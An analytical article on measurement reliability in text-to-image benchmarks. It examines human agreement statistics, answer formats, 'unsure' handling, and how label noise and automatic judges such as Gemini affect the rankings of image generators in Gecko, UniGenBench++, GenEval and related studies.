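Gecko's results link longer prompts to more disagreement, a problem that a checklist doesn't fix. Among prompts collected from existing datasets, those with the most agreement between workers averaged 54 characters, and those with the least averaged 173. Among prompts written for the benchmark, the averages were 21 and 82. Gecko chose these groups by how much workers agreed across question formats, so workers disagreed on the long prompts with checklists and word marks too. Long prompts also more often include lettering, product names and places, which are hard to judge even in short prompts.

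### Agreement in Gecko's four formats

*Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* reports human judgments of the same images in four formats. The benchmark has 2,000 prompts. Half come from existing datasets, and a language model wrote most of the other half to cover 12 skills, such as counting and lettering. Four generators each made an image for every prompt: Imagen and Muse from Google, and two versions of Stable Diffusion, SDXL and the older SD1.5.

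Forty people gave about 108,000 answers over 2,675 hours, an average of about a minute and a half per answer and 67 hours per person. The results therefore come from a small group who became very experienced.

The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each format, averaged over the four generators, or over the six pairings for the choice between two images. The ranges are in brackets.

| Format | Collected prompts | Prompts written for Gecko |
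|---|---|---|
| Word marks | 0.76 (0.66 to 0.82) | 0.69 (0.67 to 0.72) |
| Checklist | 0.66 (0.57 to 0.72) | 0.73 (0.70 to 0.75) |
| Five-point scale | 0.64 (0.36 to 0.78) | 0.58 (0.56 to 0.59) |
| Choice between two images | 0.45 (0.39 to 0.54) | 0.55 (0.49 to 0.60) |

The researchers conclude that the finer formats, word marks and the checklist, are more reliable. The results for the written prompts support this well, since the checklist's alpha was at least 0.14 higher than the scale's for every generator. On the collected prompts, the checklist's small lead comes entirely from SD1.5, for which the scale's alpha was 0.36. For the other three generators, the scale averaged 0.73 and the checklist 0.66.

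The researchers suspect that SD1.5's poor images explain the 0.36. This is doubtful, because workers rated SD1.5's images even lower on the written prompts, yet the scale's alpha there was 0.59.

Part of the finer formats' lead probably comes from collecting more answers. A checklist score averages several answers from the same worker, and averages are more reliable than single answers, as the Spearman-Brown formula describes. That benefit is real, but marking words took about 30 seconds longer per image than using the scale. At SeeTRUE's pay, the extra time would add roughly 13 to 15 cents per worker per image, more than SeeTRUE paid for an entire vote.

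If two generators both fail badly on a prompt, workers can easily agree to rate both images 1 but may have no good reason to prefer one over the other. This easy agreement that the prompt was too hard counts toward the alpha for the scale but not the alpha for choosing between two images, so low alphas for that choice don't mean that the format is bad.

The choices can also test the other formats. On the 1,256 prompts that the researchers considered reliable, scores from word marks correctly predicted which image workers would prefer 71% of the time, compared with 71% for the scale and 72% for the checklist. The finer formats had higher alphas but predicted this separate human judgement only about as well as the scale did, although the choices are noisy enough to hide a modest difference.

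### When the worst generator depends on the format

The table shows the average score of each generator on the collected prompts, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Format | Imagen | Muse | SDXL | SD1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word marks | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Five-point scale | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Checklist | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

*Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* compared image generators using four question formats. Imagen came last on word marks and the scale, while SD1.5 came last on the checklist. Workers who chose directly between the two preferred Imagen. The difference between Imagen and SD1.5 was statistically significant at a strict threshold in all four formats, but two formats favored Imagen and two favored SD1.5.

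When workers judged the written prompts, all the formats produced the same result for five of the six pairings of generators. On the collected prompts, the formats never all agreed, and in three pairings, all involving Imagen, at least two formats significantly contradicted each other. Dropping the prompts on which workers disagreed most left 531 of the 1,000, but the formats still contradicted each other on Imagen versus SD1.5.

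One possible cause is the "Unsure" option, which workers had in every format. On the collected prompts, they chose it in 44% of word-mark ratings for Imagen and 13% for SD1.5. On the scale, the shares were 20% and 10%. On the checklist, they were 31% for Imagen and 37% for SD1.5. In each of these three formats, the generator with more unsure answers also had the lower score.

If Gecko's scoring counted an unsure answer as zero, the ranking would partly measure how often workers answered "unsure". Leaving those answers out of the scale scores would raise Imagen from 0.60 to 0.75 and SD1.5 from 0.67 to 0.74, which removes SD1.5's lead. Imagen's images may also have been harder to judge. Either way, the alphas don't help to choose between the rankings, because Imagen's was similar on the scale (0.64) and the checklist (0.68). Either value would look acceptable in a paper that used only one format.

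### Marking lettering word by word

A single yes/no label for the lettering in an image can't show whether the generator got nine words right out of ten or none. In Kim and colleagues' data, only two of the 500 images for prompts that asked for text got a "Good" label.

*Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compares three formats for this task. Six annotators with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning judged images that three generators made from 30 prompts.

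For word marks, the annotators saw each word that the image should contain and marked it right or wrong. They could also mark the gaps before, between and after the words if the image had extra text there. The score is

(correct words − bad gaps) / number of words

with a minimum of zero. Suppose a sign should say "OPEN 24 HOURS". If the image says "OPEN 24 24 HOURS", all three words are right and one gap is bad, so the score is 2/3. If it says "OPEN 24 HOUSE", the score is also 2/3.

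The study defines an extreme disagreement as one in which the highest and lowest of the six scores differ by at least 40% of the range.

| Format | Krippendorff's alpha | 95% interval | Images with extreme disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes/no | 0.63 | 0.47 to 0.75 | 29% |
| Scale | 0.81 | 0.71 to 0.86 | 19% |
| Word marks, one score per image | 0.89 | 0.79 to 0.94 | 4% |

The study also calculated alpha for each word and gap, and got 0.96. The same clicks by the same six people therefore give 0.89 or 0.96, depending on whether the unit is an image or a word. This makes it hard to say how much of the rise from 0.63 to 0.89 comes from better judgements and how much from a different unit and scale.

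A scale lets annotators give partial credit for near misses, which a yes/no question doesn't. If a sign has one slightly malformed letter, three annotators might accept it and three reject it, the worst possible split. On a scale, the same people with the same opinions might give it 4s and 5s, which would count as close agreement under alpha.

The extreme-disagreement figures have the same problem. With a yes/no question, one dissenter among six is enough for an "extreme" disagreement, so the 29% means that the annotators were unanimous on 71% of images. On the scale, they can differ by one point without this counting as extreme.

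A separate test in the study, about visual flaws instead of match, shows how far the measure can mislead. When annotators rated the severity of flaws from 1 to 5, 62% of the images had extreme disagreement. When they painted over the flawed areas, none of the images did. But painted marks only count as extreme disagreement if the areas two people paint differ in size by at least 40% of the image. In the researchers' later evaluation, people painted less than 1% of the image on average, so a figure of zero was almost guaranteed.

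With 30 prompts, the confidence intervals for yes/no questions and word marks don't overlap, but the interval for the scale overlaps both. The researchers write that 30 prompts were enough to separate competing formats, which is true only of the first two. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, because the same people judged the same images in each format. Bootstrapping the difference between two alphas, by resampling whole prompts, would test this properly.

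The researchers could also compare the formats more fairly without collecting new answers. They could turn each annotator's word marks into one yes/no, with "Yes" if every word and gap is right, and calculate alpha for those answers. If alpha came out well above 0.63, the word marks would have made people more careful. If not, most of the gain would come from the finer scoring.

Word marks also measure something narrower. People who use a scale have to decide how bad a stray word is compared with a misspelled one, and they may disagree. With word marks, a formula sets those weights. It counts one wrong letter the same as a missing word, and it gives a correct three-word sign with extra text in three gaps a zero, the same as a blank sign. Annotators agree more partly because they don't have to make the hardest judgement.

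The study tested formats only for skills where its researchers expected uniform methods to be unreliable, and kept yes/no for objects, counts and positions. SeeTRUE's texts are mostly about such things, so the results are little help in judging whether it should have used a different format. It is also unclear whether crowd workers would benefit as much as the study's six specialists did.

The study recommends four or five annotators because alpha varied little between groups of four drawn from the six. But any two groups of four from the same six people share at least two members, and there is only one group of six, so the variation had to shrink as the groups grew. Alpha for four new annotators could differ much more.

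### Reference images and "unsure" answers

Some questions are hard because the worker doesn't know what the object looks like. For example, few people could say without looking it up whether a picture shows a bottle of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink named in one of Gecko's prompts.

The same six annotators judged images for 30 prompts about landmarks, artistic styles and named things such as vehicles and artworks. When they answered yes/no questions with an "Unsure" option, 63% of the answers were "Unsure". When the researchers then showed three reference pictures beside each generated image, the share fell to 2.5%. This is the study's clearest result, because the drop is far too large to be due to chance and doesn't depend on the choice of agreement coefficient.

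The improvement in agreement is much less certain:

| Format | Krippendorff's alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no without references | 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.68 |
| Yes/no with references | 0.57 | 0.47 to 0.66 |
| Scale with references | 0.64 | 0.54 to 0.72 |

The interval with references lies entirely inside the interval without them. If the calculation treats "Unsure" as a missing answer, the 0.47 is also based on only about a third of the answers, from people who thought they knew the subject, while the 0.57 is based on answers from nearly everyone.

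References also change the question. The annotator now decides whether a painting looks like three particular pictures, rather than whether it is in the style of Van Gogh, so an image in the style of a less famous period of his work could fail. If the automatic search finds a picture of the wrong landmark, all six annotators can agree on the wrong answer. Even with references, people with no background in art found styles hard to judge.

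The "Unsure" rate also depends on how much detail workers have to judge. On Gecko's written prompts, 2% to 4% of answers on the scale were "Unsure", compared with 30% to 33% on the checklist. A worker who doubts one small detail can still give the image a 4 on the scale, but the checklist has a separate question about that detail.

Researchers have to decide how to count unsure answers. Kim and colleagues let workers choose "Skip" if a pair was hard to answer. A pair needed two "Good" votes to be labelled "Good", and skips didn't count towards those two, but each skip counted as 0.5 in the average used to rank images. A pair with one "Good" and two skips is therefore labelled "Bad", but its average is 0.67, higher than that of a pair with one "Good" and two "Bad" votes.

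Treating unsure answers as missing can raise kappa without improving anyone's judgement. The crowd in the earlier example guesses on 27% of pairs and has a kappa of 0.73. If those workers clicked "Unsure" instead of guessing, and the researchers dropped those answers, kappa would rise to 1. The remaining labels would all be correct, but the hard 27% of pairs would have no label.

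## What the labels do to benchmark results

An automatic judge earns a point when its answer matches a pair's label, so it earns nothing for a right answer when the label is wrong. Label errors therefore limit how high a judge can score. Some kinds of error can also cause judges or generators to be ranked in the wrong order.

### The highest score a judge can expect

If workers only make occasional mistakes, 1.5% of the majority labels are wrong, and a judge that is right about every pair scores 98.5%. If workers instead guess on 27% of pairs, the same judge matches half of the labels on those pairs on average, so its expected score is about 87%.

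The second limit is the best score a judge can expect. On any benchmark, if guesses cause all the disagreement between workers, this limit equals their pairwise agreement, because two guessers disagree half the time and a perfect judge disagrees with a guessed label half the time. The agreement is 87% for the image-text pairs that SeeTRUE's workers labelled.

Wrong labels also shrink the gaps between judges. Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with the judge's own mistakes. A judge that is truly right on a share a of the pairs then scores

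a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The first term covers pairs where the judge and the label are both right, and the second covers pairs where both are wrong. The measured gap between two judges is therefore 1 − 2e times its true size. A true gap of 10 points shrinks to 9.7 points if workers slip and 7.3 if they guess.

Chance can also produce a gap between two equally good judges. Suppose both are right on every clear pair and answer the guessed pairs independently. On a test of 200 pairs, their scores would be three or more points apart more than a quarter of the time, so a result of 87% against 90% could be due to chance. On 8,527 pairs, they would rarely differ by as much as one point. A score of 90% on a test of that size would show that the workers had not been guessing on all of those 27%.

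Misreadings that workers share do more damage, because they can rank a worse judge above a better one. In the crowd that makes occasional slips and also overlooks a wrong detail in 10% of pairs, about 11% of the majority labels are wrong. A perfect judge scores 89% against those labels, while a judge that overlooks the same details as the workers but is otherwise perfect scores 98.5%.

### ROC AUC and SeeTRUE's 2023 results

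Most of the judges that Yarom and colleagues tested give each pair a score instead of a yes or no. To avoid choosing a cut-off for each judge, the researchers used ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen matching pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen mismatched pair, with ties counting as half.

For example, suppose a judge gives two matching pairs scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and gives three mismatched pairs 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The judge scores the match higher in five of the six possible comparisons between a match and a mismatch, so its AUC is 5/6, or 83%. Random scores give 50% on average, whatever the balance of matches and mismatches.

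Guessed labels can also lower AUC less than they lower accuracy. If workers guess on 27% of pairs and a judge gives all of those pairs a middling score, chance decides only the comparisons between two guessed pairs, which are about 7% of the total. That judge can expect an AUC of 96%, while a judge that gives the same pairs confident scores can expect only 87%.

Yarom and colleagues introduced two methods for judging image-text match. The first, VQ², generates questions from the text, uses a second model to estimate the probability that each expected answer is true of the image, and averages those probabilities. The second is PaLI, an image-and-text model that they trained further on labelled pairs. The table compares the AUC of both methods with that of two older models, CLIP and BLIP2. The average comes first, followed by results for the four parts that crowd workers labelled.

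| Judge | Average | DrawBench | COCO t2i | COCO-Con | PickaPic-Con | SNLI-VE | Winoground | EditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63.3 | 59.2 | 58.8 | 71.1 | 66.8 | 66.6 | 53.6 | 67.1 |
| BLIP2, trained further on COCO | 72.7 | 65.7 | 73.3 | 85.8 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| VQ² | 80.0 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 87.1 | 81.7 | 88.0 | 63.5 | 73.6 |
| PaLI, trained on SNLI-VE | 79.7 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 91.2 | 83.7 | 95.1 | 61.7 | 65.5 |
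| PaLI, trained on SNLI-VE and the new datasets | 82.9 | 86.8 | 83.2 | 91.0 | 85.9 | 94.2 | 61.8 | 77.2 |
| Average of VQ² and the last PaLI | 84.1 | 87.8 | 85.1 | 93.0 | 87.3 | 93.9 | 63.5 | 78.4 |

These results are no longer current, but they show how label errors affect benchmark rankings. VQ² scored 0.3 points higher on average than the PaLI model trained only on SNLI-VE. By a standard approximation, the uncertainty in each average is larger than that, so the result is a tie.

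The tie also depends on SNLI-VE's labels. About 1,000 of its pairs, or roughly 8.5% of those labeled as mismatches, seem to be matches. A perfect judge would give those pairs high scores and get an AUC of about 96. If VQ² scored them as highly as other matches, the wrong labels lowered its AUC on SNLI-VE by about 3.5 points and its average by half a point, which is more than its lead.

PaLI scored 95.1 on the same labels, almost as high as a perfect judge could expect, but it is unlikely to have been nearly perfect. Its training pairs came from the same dataset and had the same kind of error, so it had probably learned to give low scores to some true matches.

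Label errors are not the main reason judges score low on Winoground. Between 3% and 6% of the labels are wrong for this use, so a perfect judge could still score about 94 to 97, but the best judge scored 63.5. On Winoground's original task, in which a judge must correctly match two captions to two images, VQ² succeeded on 30.5% of the examples and people on 85.5%.

Judges with an AUC in the 80s were still useful for choosing images. In Yarom and colleagues' test on COCO captions, randomly picked Stable Diffusion 1.4 images had a human-labelled quality score of 68.6, compared with 74.6 for the images that CLIP ranked first, 86.4 for VQ²'s first choices and 88.2 for PaLI's.

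### UniGenBench++'s human study

UniGenBench++ gives a more recent and more detailed comparison of judges with people. Wang and colleagues drew three cases for every combination of ten generators, two languages (English and Chinese), two prompt lengths (short and long) and ten kinds of requirement. Each of the 1,200 cases consists of a prompt, an image and one requirement from the prompt.

Five annotators read shared guidelines and worked examples, then each judged all 1,200 cases in random order without a time limit. They worked independently and could not see the generator's name, the automatic verdict or one another's answers. Each label was the answer that at least three of them gave.

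Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 overall. It ranged from 0.71 for long Chinese prompts to 0.77 for short English ones, and varied more between kinds of requirement. The last column shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro, the benchmark's automatic judge, matched the majority.

| Requirement | Fleiss' kappa among people | Gemini matched the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.81 | 90.0% |
| Attributes, such as colour and number | 0.79 | 89.2% |
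| Layout | 0.77 | 88.3% |
| World knowledge | 0.75 | 87.5% |
| Lettering | 0.74 | 87.5% |
| Actions | 0.72 | 86.7% |
| Combined features | 0.68 | 83.3% |
| Relationships between objects | 0.67 | 83.3% |
| Grammar, such as negation | 0.65 | 84.2% |
| Logical reasoning | 0.63 | 80.0% |

Each row is based on 120 cases, so small differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance. Across the ten rows, though, Gemini differed from people most often where people differed most from one another, with a correlation of 0.97.

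Noisy labels explain only part of this. For logical reasoning, two people agreed 86% of the time, so a judge could score at least 86% on average even if all the disagreement between people came from guessing. Gemini scored 80%, and it also scored below the equivalent figure for each of the other nine kinds of requirement.

Across the whole study, two annotators agreed 91% of the time. That figure is the worst-case limit on a perfect judge's score against the majority labels, and the real limit is probably higher. When Wang and colleagues set one annotator aside, the other four split two against two on only 3% of cases. Such splits would have occurred in about 7% of cases if all disagreement came from guesses, and about 1% if it all came from slips. A mixture of guesses and slips that fits the observed 3% would make roughly 3% of the majority labels wrong, so a perfect judge could expect to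 score about 97%, if the annotators shared no misreadings.

### Automatic judges against people

Wang and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority of the other four, leaving out ties, and found that they matched on 94.8% of cases. They call this figure a reference rather than a strict ceiling. The limit of about 97% suggests they are right, because a good judge could agree with the majority more often than one person does. Leaving out ties also makes the test slightly easier for the person than for the automatic judges.

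Gemini matched the majority on 86% of 1,200 cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 87%. The 12-case difference could be due to chance.

These percentages look better than they are because most images met their requirement. By majority vote, the annotators passed 992 of the 1,200 cases. A judge that accepted every case would match the majority 83% of the time, only three points below Gemini. Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement expected by chance.

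| Judge | Matches the majority | Cohen's kappa | Failures caught, out of 208 | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, against the other four | 94.8% | 0.78 | | |
| GPT-5.6 | 87% | 0.56 | 140 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 0.53 | 135 | 0.96 |
| Wang and colleagues' own judge | 83% | 0.57 | about 200 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76% | 0.21 | 80 | 0.90 |
| Accepts everything | 83% | 0 | 0 | |

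Gemini accepted 73 images that the majority of labelers had failed, more than a third of all the images the majority failed. It also rejected 95 that the majority had passed, about two in five of its rejections.

The judge that Wang and colleagues trained to copy Gemini has a lower match rate than Gemini but a higher kappa. Those two figures imply that it accepted only about two thirds of the cases, so it caught nearly every failure but rejected about a fifth of the images that people had passed. A team filtering out bad images might prefer this stricter judge, but a team reporting a generator's success rate should prefer Gemini, whose overall pass rate of 81% was close to the human rate of 83%.

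The researchers also sorted Gemini's 168 disagreements with the majority by cause. They attributed 89 to requirements with several conditions, or to ambiguous positions, relations and actions. Another 36 involved borderline visual evidence, 22 involved lettering, and 21 involved subjective or vague requirements. So about a third of the disagreements may be partly due to the image or the question rather than the judge.

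### When errors cancel in a ranking

Gemini got one case in seven wrong, but it ranked the ten generators almost as people did. The top three were the same and in the same order, and the rank correlation was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order.

Errors can cancel because a generator's score is an average. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects a share m of good images and wrongly accepts a share f of bad ones. If q is the true share of good images, the generator's score is

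q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f

If m and f are the same for every generator and add up to less than one, a higher q gives a higher score. The judge then ranks the generators correctly, apart from chance, even though its scores are wrong. The gaps between generators shrink to 1 − m − f of their true size, so it takes more images to detect them.

Overall, Gemini wrongly rejected 9.6% of the good images and accepted 35% of the bad ones. If those rates had applied to every generator, the best one, GPT-4o-1.5, would have scored about 87% and the worst, SDXL, about 69%. Gemini gave them 92.5% and 60.0%, close to the human scores of 94.2% and 60.8%. Its wrong rejections and wrong acceptances nearly balanced within each generator, possibly because a weak generator's failures are more obvious, so a judge misses fewer of them.

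| Generator | Human score | Gemini's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-1.5 | 94.2 | 92.5 | −1.7 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 92.5 | 90.8 | −1.7 |
| Seedream-4.5 | 90.8 | 87.5 | −3.3 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 87.5 | 82.5 | −5.0 |
| Imagen-4.0-Ultra | 85.8 | 85.0 | −0.8 |
| Z-Image | 84.2 | 83.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 80.8 | 79.2 | −1.6 |
| Hunyuan-Image-2.1 | 77.5 | 76.7 | −0.8 |
| DALL-E-3 | 72.5 | 70.8 | −1.7 |
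| SDXL | 60.8 | 60.0 | −0.8 |

Gemini lowered most generators' scores by one or two points, which did not change their order. It lowered FLUX.2-dev's score by five points, which moved it from fourth place to sixth. Each generator had 120 cases, so five points is six cases, and the drop could be due to chance. The table shows no sign that Gemini favoured images from other Google models. Nano Banana Pro lost 1.7 points and Imagen 0.8, compared with an average loss of 1.8.

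A high rank correlation is weak evidence that a judge is accurate when generators differ as much as these do. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did worse than a judge that accepts everything, yet its ranking of the generators still had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. Almost any judge that looks at the images can tell a generator that gets 61% right from one that gets 94% right, but it is harder to separate generators a point or two apart.

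### When errors favour one generator

Labeling errors don't cancel out if workers miss one generator's typical mistakes more often than another's. Suppose generator A gives the wrong number of objects in 10% of its images and is otherwise perfect, while generator B leaves out an object in 8% of its images, so B is better. If workers overlook 70% of wrong counts but only 5% of missing objects, A appears to fail on 3% of images and B on 7.6%. More workers or images would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

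The same thing happens if a judge misreads one generator's visual style, or if a question format penalizes it, as Gecko's formats did when they gave conflicting results for Imagen and Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Resampling a benchmark's prompts accounts for the choice of prompts but not for the judge's mistakes, so a narrow confidence interval doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. In the full UniGenBench++ ranking, Imagen-4.0-Ultra was fourth, just ahead of FLUX.2-dev with a lead of 1.7 points. Wang and colleagues resampled the prompts 10,000 times, and the 95% interval for Imagen's rank covered only fourth place. But Gemini had judged all of these images, and in the human study it was 4.2 points harsher on FLUX.2-dev than on Imagen. If that difference held across the benchmark, people would put FLUX.2-dev ahead.

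Leaving out cases can also favour some generators. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), a benchmark of 801 very hard prompts, drops a task when its automatic judge can't locate the relevant objects in an image, which happens more often with weaker generators. If a weak generator succeeds on 5 tasks out of 100 and the judge drops 40 of its failures, its score rises from 5% to about 8%, although the images are the same.

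### How many judgements a ranking needs

Wang and colleagues also tested how many human-labelled cases it takes to rank image generators. They repeatedly drew smaller samples from their 1,200 cases, ranked the ten generators by the human labels in each sample, and compared each ranking with the one from all 1,200.

| Cases in the sample | Votes needed, with five per case | Mean rank correlation | Range of 95% of samples |
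|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 0.59 | 0.13 to 0.91 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.39 to 0.94 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 0.83 | 0.62 to 0.97 |
| 600 | 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.74 to 0.99 |
| 800 | 4,000 | 0.93 | 0.81 to 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.97 | 0.91 to 1.00 |

With 100 cases, each generator gets only ten, and the ranking of generators of similar quality is close to useless. Wang and colleagues recommend 600 to 800 cases as a practical sample size for a study like theirs.

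These figures are too optimistic because each sample is part of the full set it is compared with. A sample of 600 supplies half of the 1,200 cases, so the same chance results affect both rankings. At 1,200 the correlation is exactly 1 because both rankings use the same cases.

The ten human scores have a standard deviation of about 10 points, and each score has a standard error of about 3.3 points with 120 cases per generator or 4.7 with 60. By a rough calculation that treats the cases as independent, scores from 600 cases should have an ordinary correlation of 0.95 with scores from the full set that contains them, but only about 0.85 with scores from a new set of 1,200. Wang and colleagues used the same prompts for all ten generators, which would make the real loss of correlation somewhat smaller.

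The sample size needed also depends on how similar the generators are. Otani and colleagues' figures of 100 and 500 prompts were for four generators that differed widely. If two generators succeed on 92% and 94% of cases, the standard error of the difference is about 3.3 points with 120 cases each. The difference would be three times its standard error with about 2,900 cases each.

### Judges that agree with each other

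When human labels cost too much to collect, agreement between several automatic judges doesn't guarantee that they are right, because they can share mistakes just as human workers can.

GenOlympiad compares the answers of its automatic judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with crowd-sourced labels. The judge answers simple questions directly. For many of the harder ones, such as how many dice are in a picture, it first draws boxes or lines on the image, and a program then counts or measures them. Hu and colleagues had 41 people on Prolific answer 365 of the questions, with three people per question. The majority answer matched the judge's on 348 questions, or 95.3%. On 117 hard questions that needed drawing, agreement was 68.4% without the drawings and 91.5% with them.

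They then put the same 365 questions to GPT-5.6 and GPT-4.1:

| Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and the human majority | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 and GPT-4.1 | 97.6% |

The models agreed more with each other than with people, which suggests that they share mistakes. Hu and colleagues instead take the agreement between models as a sign that their method is robust. Gemini differed from the human majority on 17 questions and from GPT-5.6 on only 12, so on at least five questions GPT-5.6 gave the same answer as Gemini, against the human majority. If GPT-5.6 also differed from the human majority on 17 questions, the two models shared 11 of those differences, whereas two judges that made independent mistakes would share about one.

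When models differ from the human labels in the same way, the models might be right, since three people can also miscount dice. Only someone who looks closely at those images can settle it, and they are a good place to start because there are so few of them. Agreement between models can't replace the comparison with people.

The risk is greater when one model does several jobs. *TRACE-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests generators that combine details from several reference pictures, such as the pattern of a robe from one and a person from another. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the reference pictures, wrote the prompts and judged the results. If it mistakes a woven pattern for a printed one when describing a picture, it may make the same mistake when judging, and a generator that copies the pattern faithfully could lose the point. People inspected the prompts, which would catch some of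 these errors.

TRACE-Bench gives the four leading generators overall scores between 0.80 and 0.82, and the fifth scores 0.66. The judge in UniGenBench++ was up to five points harsher on one generator. A similar difference here could easily reorder the first four but not close the gap to the fifth. TRACE-Bench also finds that generators are better at arranging a scene (about 0.91) than at extracting a detail from a picture (0.74 at best), but this comparison depends on Gemini being about equally accurate on both kinds of question. In UniGenBench++, Gemini's accuracy varied by ten points between kinds of requirement.

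To check whether Gemini's own quirks had produced the ranking, Wang and colleagues replaced it with GPT-5.6, which wrote a new set of 150 prompts and judged the images. The new ranking of the ten generators had a correlation of 0.92 with the original. This makes it unlikely that Gemini's quirks produced the ranking, but mistakes common to both models could still have affected it.

### GenEval and how a judge goes out of date

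A judge's labels can match people's well when a benchmark appears and badly a few years later. *GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is a well-known example. Its judge is built around an object detector, a model that finds and outlines objects in a picture. For "a photo of three dogs", the detector has to find exactly three dogs. For prompts about position, a program compares the centres of the objects. For prompts about colour, the program blanks out the background around each object, and CLIP then classifies the object's colour. An image passes only if every check succeeds.

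Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 annotations on Mechanical Turk, five for each of 1,200 images. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and IF-XL generated 400 images each, and the other 400 came from a search of a large image collection. Workers listed the objects they saw, then gave the number, colour and position of the objects named in the prompt.

GenEval agreed with the workers 83% of the time, and two workers agreed with each other 88% of the time. A judge that always gave the majority answer would agree with individual workers more often, about 94% of the time, as calculated from the 88% and the 860 images on which the workers were unanimous. GenEval is therefore about 11 points short of the best possible result, rather than the five points suggested by the agreement between workers.

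GenEval agreed with the workers on 91% of the 860 unanimous images. Disputed images therefore explain some of its errors, but it still got about 77 of the unanimous images wrong. It had trouble with overlapping objects of the same kind, objects with holes, and simple drawings.

CLIPScore agreed with the workers 80% of the time, but only after Ghosh and colleagues had used the same labels to pick the best cut-off for each type of prompt. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) later tested how well judges rank images from GenEval by human rating, and CLIPScore's rank correlation was only 0.07. The two results may involve different versions of CLIP, but they show that a tuned cut-off can hide how poorly a metric ranks images.

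The best generator in 2023 passed 61% of GenEval's checks. According to Hu and colleagues, recent ones pass about 90%. At that level, the detector's mistakes can cause most of the apparent failures. Suppose a generator gets 97% of its images right, and the detector rejects 8% of the correct images and accepts half of the wrong ones. The generator scores 91%, and about eight of the nine missing points come from correct images that the detector rejected. With the same detector, a perfect generator would score 92%.

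In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a large human study to compare GenEval's scores with human judgments of images from newer generators. The two had been close when GenEval came out, but for recent generators they differed by as much as 17.7 percentage points. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift and conclude that recent generators had already mastered GenEval's prompts, although its scores didn't show it.

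Their replacement has harder prompts that combine more details. Its scoring method, Soft-TIFA, asks a model about each detail separately and combines the probabilities of the answers, so a doubtful detail lowers the score without failing the whole image. In Marjit and colleagues' comparison, Soft-TIFA had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings of GenEval's images, compared with 0.48 for GenEval's detector. Part of the difference comes from the scale, because a pass-or-fail score can't reproduce the finer steps in people's ratings.
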